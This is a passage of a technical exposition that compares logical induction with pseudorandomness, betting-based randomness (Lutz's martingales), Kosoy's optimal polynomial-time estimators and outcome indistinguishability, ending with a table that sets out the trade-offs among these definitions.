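The definition is too narrow for some sequences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are all true if a certain distant digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 50 cents seems right for each new block. But if the fourth block is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and a false fifth block would cut that share to 10% or less. The share never settles, so no frequency p fits. The definition can be repaired by allowing only weightings that place a limited total weight on the statements between day n and some later day f(n), by which time the nth statement can be decided. One block then can't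 count thousands of times, and the prices again approach 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict.

This kind of pseudorandomness differs from Yao's in the information the opponent receives. A next-bit predictor receives all the earlier bits, while a weighting receives only the day number and the prices. The weighting can therefore use an earlier truth value only if its program has time to compute it or the prices reflect it. But the prices may contain information that no polynomial-time program could compute, and the digits of π have to look random even to a weighting that uses this information.

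The definition also sets no rate at which the ratio must approach p. An earlier version, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), sets one. It defines an "irreducible pattern" using programs that select statements within a time limit. Among the first m statements a program selects, the share that are provable may differ from p only by an amount that depends on m, the program's length and one constant c. If a coin with probability p decided whether each statement was provable, a suitable c would exist with probability one.

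### Gamblers with limited time

Limiting frequencies miss some patterns that a gambler could exploit. Suppose the nth coin in a sequence comes up heads with probability 1/2 + 1/√n, starting at n = 5. The bias eventually falls below any given level, so a weighting that does not depend on current or future tosses gives a limiting frequency of one half. But a gambler who knows the bias can become infinitely rich, by the earlier calculation for biased coins.

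Jack Lutz defined randomness directly by betting. As *Sub-computable Boundedness Randomness* (2014) explains, he built on work by Claus-Peter Schnorr. The gambler bets on the bits of an infinite sequence in order, at even odds, and can stake no more than it has. If d(w) is its capital after the bits w, then

d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1)) / 2,

where w0 and w1 are w followed by a 0 or a 1. A function d that satisfies this equation and is never negative is called a martingale. It succeeds on a sequence if the capital has no upper limit along that sequence. In *Polynomial Space Randomness in Analysis* (2015), a martingale counts as efficient if a program can compute it to within 2^−s in time polynomial in s plus the number of bits seen. A sequence is polynomial-time random if no efficient martingale succeeds on it.

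The gambler's win condition, unlimited profit with limited risk, is nearly that of the logical induction criterion. But the gambler tests the bits by betting at fixed odds, whereas a trader in logical induction tests the market's prices against fixed truths. Because the odds never react to the gambler's bets, the gambler may switch abruptly from one side to the other, and the definition needs no continuity rule. It also doesn't need to value bets in plausible worlds, because each bet is settled at once.

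A trader can choose which sentences to bet on and in what order, but a martingale must bet on bits in a fixed order. *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (2018) studies betting games, in which the bits encode the answers to a decision problem and the gambler chooses which bit to bet on next. Even with this freedom, no polynomial-time betting game succeeds on every problem that a program can solve in exponential time.

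We can construct a polynomial-time random sequence without any hardness assumption, by a method that resembles the logical induction algorithm. We list all efficient gamblers, using time limits as TradingFirm does. Gambler k joins at the kth bit with 2^−k dollars, so the gamblers together never bring in more than $1. We then choose each bit so that the gamblers as a group don't gain. Such a bit always exists because the bets are at even odds, so whatever the group would gain on one outcome, it would lose on the other. For example, if one gambler stakes 10 cents on a 1 and another stakes 15 cents on a 0, the group loses 5 cents on a 1, so the next bit is a 1. The group never has more than $1, so gambler k can multiply its starting money by at most 2^k.

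This construction must take longer than any of the gamblers, because if a polynomial-time program could compute the sequence, a gambler could run that program and win every bet. A cryptographic generator with a fixed seed therefore never produces a polynomial-time random sequence, because some gambler's program contains the seed. The cryptographic definition avoids this problem by choosing the seed at random after fixing the distinguisher, so the generator can be faster than its opponents if a hardness assumption holds.

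Lutz's gamblers also don't toss coins, which may matter. *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations* (2017) considers the case where coin-tossing programs can solve, in polynomial time, every problem in some class that allows more than polynomial time. There would then be a polynomial-time random sequence whose nth bit a coin-tossing program could compute in polynomial time with error probability 2^−n. A gambler who tosses coins could win nearly every bet on it. Theorists generally doubt the assumption, but the example shows that safety from efficient deterministic gamblers does not by itself imply safety from PPT ones.

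### How fast the gambler wins

Schnorr's objection to unlimited profit as a test of success also applies to traders. According to *The Arithmetical Complexity of Dimension and Randomness*, he pointed out that a gambler's capital may grow too slowly for any computation to detect. He therefore required a successful gambler to exceed some computable, ever-growing target infinitely often. This makes it harder to win, so more sequences count as random. On some sequences, a computable gambler's capital grows without limit, but never at a rate that any program can specify. *Sub-computable Boundedness Randomness* adapts the idea to gamblers with limited memory by adding a function that limits how long they may take to succeed.

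Lutz also graded a gambler's success by how fast the capital grows, which leads to a notion of dimension. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) defines the dimension of a sequence as the smallest s for which, roughly, a gambler's capital can grow like 2^((1−s)n) over n bits. Coins that land heads 60% of the time have dimension about 0.971, because the best strategy multiplies the capital by about 2^0.029 per toss. A coin whose bias shrinks like 1/√n produces a sequence of dimension 1, the same as a fair coin, even though a gambler can make unlimited profit from it. The logical induction criterion is stricter because it rules out unlimited profit even when the profit grows too slowly to affect dimension.

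Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtained a limit on profit that applies after every bit. The predictor in this work gives odds on each bit, and its opponents are rival hypotheses that may use the predictor's own forecasts. On every sequence, the total advantage of a rival, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities assigned to what happened, is at most

(K + C) × ln 2,

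where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rival from forecasts and C is a constant. In betting terms, the rival can multiply its capital by at most 2^(K+C). If K + C is 100, the factor is about 1.3 × 10^30.

This is close to the numerical version of the logical induction criterion sketched earlier, with program length determining how much an opponent can win. However, the predictor depends on a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction, much as continuity prevents contradictions when a market prices sentences about its own prices. For some reflective oracles, a program can approach the answers in the limit, but no ordinary program can compute them outright.

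### The best efficient estimate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of a friend who sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. This number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to nearly 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). The bet is worth taking because the chance is above 1/11, even though the number turns out not to be prime (it is 271 × 28,099).

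Kosoy defines what makes such an estimate a good one by looking at many similar questions. For each size k there is a probability distribution over questions x, each with an answer f(x) of 0 or 1. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time program Q, there is a negligible function ε such that

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k).

The average is over questions of size k and any coin tosses. Squared error is a sensible measure because someone who believes that the answer is 1 with probability p minimizes the expected error by reporting p. Other versions replace "negligible" with another class of small functions, such as those below a constant times 1/k, or give P and Q some advice. (The licence plates only illustrate the idea. Polynomial-time programs can test whether a number is prime, so the optimal estimator would simply do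 so.)

The definition has a second form that is easy to read as a bet. Let S(x) be the number of shares that a trader buys in the statement f(x) = 1 at price P(x), with S(x) between −1 and 1. The trader's average profit is

δ = average of S(x) × (f(x) − P(x)).

If δ is positive, the estimate P(x) + δ × S(x) has an average squared error at least δ² lower than P's. A trader that earns 10 cents per question would let us lower the error by 0.01. Conversely, if some Q has a lower error than P, buying Q(x) − P(x) shares is profitable on average. So an estimator is optimal, up to a square root of the error, if no efficient trader with limited stakes can expect more than a negligible profit on a random question. The conversion may require a very short advice string that specifies a suitable δ for each k.

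The same test also guarantees calibration with an explicit error bound. If an optimal estimator gives probabilities between 70% and 80% to a share α of all questions, the proportion of those questions whose answer is 1 lies within √(ε/α) of that range. For example, if ε is one in a million and α is 1%, the error is at most one percentage point. The corresponding theorem for logical inductors guarantees calibration only in the limit, and only where the frequency of truth converges.

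Kosoy also connects the definition to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Let f be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. The task is to estimate, given f(x) and another string y of the same length as x, the probability that x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The constant estimate of 50% is optimal. If a program had an average squared error of 1/4 − δ, we could answer "odd" with the probability it gives and be right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. By a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, a non-negligible δ would be enough to recover x from f(x), contradicting the assumption that f is one-way.

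Digits of π at Ackermann positions do not work in the same way, because there is only one question for each n. Where the digit is not a 7, the program that always answers "not a 7" makes no error, while an estimate of 10% has a non-negligible squared error of 0.01. At every other n, the program that always answers "a 7" makes no error. An optimal estimator would have to match both programs wherever they are right, so it would have to identify which digits are 7s. A logical inductor settles on 10 cents because of the long-run frequency of 7s, but an average over one question does not include that frequency.

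Some problems therefore have no optimal estimator without advice. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator without advice does exist for problems where an efficient program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The question about f(x) meets this condition because the program can pick x first. To answer a question, the estimator generates practice questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With programs of up to 20 bits, Kosoy's construction tests about 2 million programs on 160,000 practice questions. If each run may take up to 2^20 steps, the total is about 3.5 × 10^17 steps. This total grows only polynomially with the time limit, because the maximum program length grows with the logarithm of the time limit.

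This existence theorem uses a weaker error class than "negligible" because a rival may need k² steps, while the estimator tries only programs that stop within k. But the squared error is never above 1, so raising the limit from k to k², then to k⁴ and so on, can reduce it by 0.01 or more at most 100 times. The estimator can therefore be clearly worse than the rival at only a limited number of these scales, although the theorem doesn't identify them. Similarly, the bound on a trader's profit in logical induction limits the number of mistakes but doesn't show when they occur.

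Kosoy's definition also partly fills a gap in the logical induction criterion, which places no useful limit on the price of A given B once the axioms refute B. Suppose one wants the probability that f(x) = 1 given that x is in some set M. If it is hard enough for efficient programs to detect that x is not in M, any two optimal estimators nearly agree on this probability, even for most x outside M, where the premise is false.

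### Forecasts that pass for reality

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the cryptographic test directly to forecasts. For example, a program might predict each patient's chance of surviving for five years. A medical board then receives patients' files, each with an outcome that either really happened or came from tossing a coin weighted to the predicted probability. The forecasts pass if the board can't tell which kind of outcome it has.

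Let p(i) be the forecast for a randomly chosen person i. For a class of tests and a number ε > 0, the forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if every test A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A = 1 on a real outcome] − Pr[A = 1 on a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

The forecasts need not be close to the true probabilities. If half the patients are certain to survive and half certain to die, but no efficient test can tell the groups apart, a forecast of 50% for everyone passes.

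The gap in this definition is also a trader's profit. Let p*(i) be the true probability for person i. If A(i, 1) and A(i, 0) are the test's answers for survival and death, the gap before taking the absolute value equals

average of (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)) × (p*(i) − p(i)).

This is the average profit from buying A(i, 1) − A(i, 0) shares in each person's survival at the forecast price. For example, a test that answers 1 only for smokers who survive corresponds to buying one share in each smoker's survival, which makes a profit if the forecasts for smokers are too low on average.

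Secure encryption is a special case. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a standard cryptographic game, in which a player sees a sample from one of two distributions and guesses which one it came from, and treats the hidden bit as an outcome that depends on the sample. The encryption game can be treated the same way, with the ciphertext in place of the patient. The forecast for the hidden bit is 50%, and the test outputs 1 if an adversary's guess matches the outcome. On real outcomes, the test outputs 1 with the adversary's probability of winning, and on simulated outcomes it does so with probability exactly one half. The difference is the adversary's advantage, which in this setting equals a trader's profit.

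### Building the forecasts

Dwork and colleagues construct good forecasts by repeated auditing. They start with a forecast of 50% for everyone. Whenever some test has a gap larger than ε, they change the forecast for each person by ε × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)), with the sign chosen to reduce the error, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. As in the calculation for Kosoy's estimators, each change lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least ε². This average starts at no more than 1/4, so the process stops after at most 1/(4ε²) changes, or 25 if ε is 0.1.

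If each test is a circuit of s gates, the final forecaster needs on the order of s/ε² gates, however complicated reality is. This requires no hardness assumption. As in logical induction, the forecaster is larger than its opponents, but here only by a factor on the order of 1/ε².

This result covers boards that see only the files, or the files and the forecasts for the same patients. A stronger board can also request forecasts for other patients, real or imaginary. If each test makes q such queries, the circuit for every change must contain about q copies of the previous forecaster, so its size grows to s × q^t after t changes. With 10 queries and 25 changes, q^t is 10^25. An even stronger board can also read the forecaster's code, and the bound on the forecaster's size then grows doubly exponentially as ε shrinks.

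If certain problems are hard, a forecaster must sometimes run for much longer than the tests it has to pass, because tests that can query it can use its forecasts in their own computations. Dwork and colleagues describe cases in several groups, where the outcomes in each group are values of a harder function than in the group before. A test for the second group can run quickly by using forecasts from the first, and a test for the third can use forecasts from the second. The functions are chosen so that a test can correct occasional wrong values. To pass all these tests, the forecaster must compute the hardest function, although each test runs quickly. Assuming that it is hard to count groups of k mutually connected points in a network, they prove that there are sets of efficient tests that no efficient forecaster can pass. They conclude that people who audit risk predictions in courts should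 at least be able to query the program.

Traders similarly gain computing power when their formulas use prices they could not have computed themselves. But the patients' outcomes do not depend on the forecasts, so Dwork and colleagues don't need a continuity rule or a fixed-point theorem. They can run each test on the current forecaster and use the result to correct it.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

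More recent work extends outcome indistinguishability to new tests and data. *Panprediction* (2025) applies it to decisions. When someone uses the forecasts to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, the average loss under real outcomes must nearly equal the average under simulated ones. This must hold for each of several measures of loss and within each of many groups. A hospital could therefore use the forecasts to estimate the average loss from its own treatment policy, even for patient groups that it chooses later from a fixed list.

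*Defensive Generation* (2026) drops the assumption that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which brings the setting closer to a market where a new question arrives every day. It also allows outcomes more complicated than yes or no, and infinite classes of tests. Earlier methods for such outcomes had to go through the tests one by one, so they were inefficient for very large classes.

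For any finite family of tests, *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) constructs deterministic forecasts whose errors have little correlation with any test in the family. Its method resembles the logical induction algorithm in that it combines the tests into one weighted mixture, as TradingFirm combines traders, and chooses forecasts that withstand the mixture. It then changes the weights, repeats the process, and finally averages the forecasts. The method also needs suitable intervals of candidate forecasts as input.

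*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) turns the definition into a practical check. It trains a distinguisher on data that the classifier has not seen and tests whether it can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. If the distinguisher succeeds, this shows that the classifier's probabilities are wrong. If it does not, the result is weaker evidence for those probabilities than a proof about a whole class of tests, since another distinguisher might have succeeded.

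### What each definition gives up

| Definition | Opponent | What counts as a win | When the guarantee begins | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic generator | PPT distinguisher | A non-negligible gap | At an unknown n for each opponent | Needed |
| Pseudorandom questions | Efficient weighting that can use prices | A limiting frequency other than p | Only in the limit | Needed for examples such as the digits of π |
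| Betting randomness | Deterministic polynomial-time gambler | Unlimited capital | No deadline for winning | Not needed |
| Optimal estimator | Polynomial-time estimator | A squared error lower by more than the allowed amount | Depends on the error class | Not needed if questions come with answers |
| Outcome indistinguishability | A fixed class of tests | A gap above ε | At once | Not needed |

Betting randomness uses the same standard of unlimited profit as the logical induction criterion, but without plausible worlds or continuous trades. It has no prices, because the odds are always even, and it applies only to bits that the gambler soon sees. The definition of pseudorandom questions does include a market with prices, but it describes the questions rather than the quality of the reasoner. It leads to good prices only in combination with the logical induction criterion.

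Kosoy's estimators replace the trader's single, endless account with an average over questions of one size, so a small advantage counts as it does in cryptography. However, someone has to choose the distribution of questions, and the definition can't justify a probability of 10% for a single digit of π. Outcome indistinguishability also removes the unknown starting point, because it fixes ε and the class of tests in advance, as concrete security does. But it protects only against tests on the list or within the size limit, while the logical induction criterion covers every polynomial-time trader.

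Kosoy's estimators and outcome indistinguishability also require every question to have an answer to measure the forecast against, a restriction Kosoy chose deliberately. We can settle a bet on whether 7614829 is prime in a known amount of time, but nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet that no odd perfect number exists (a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors). The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle a bet on whether there is an infinite size between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. A market prices all three statements, so Garrabrant and colleagues had to count profits that a trader may never collect in order to test those prices.
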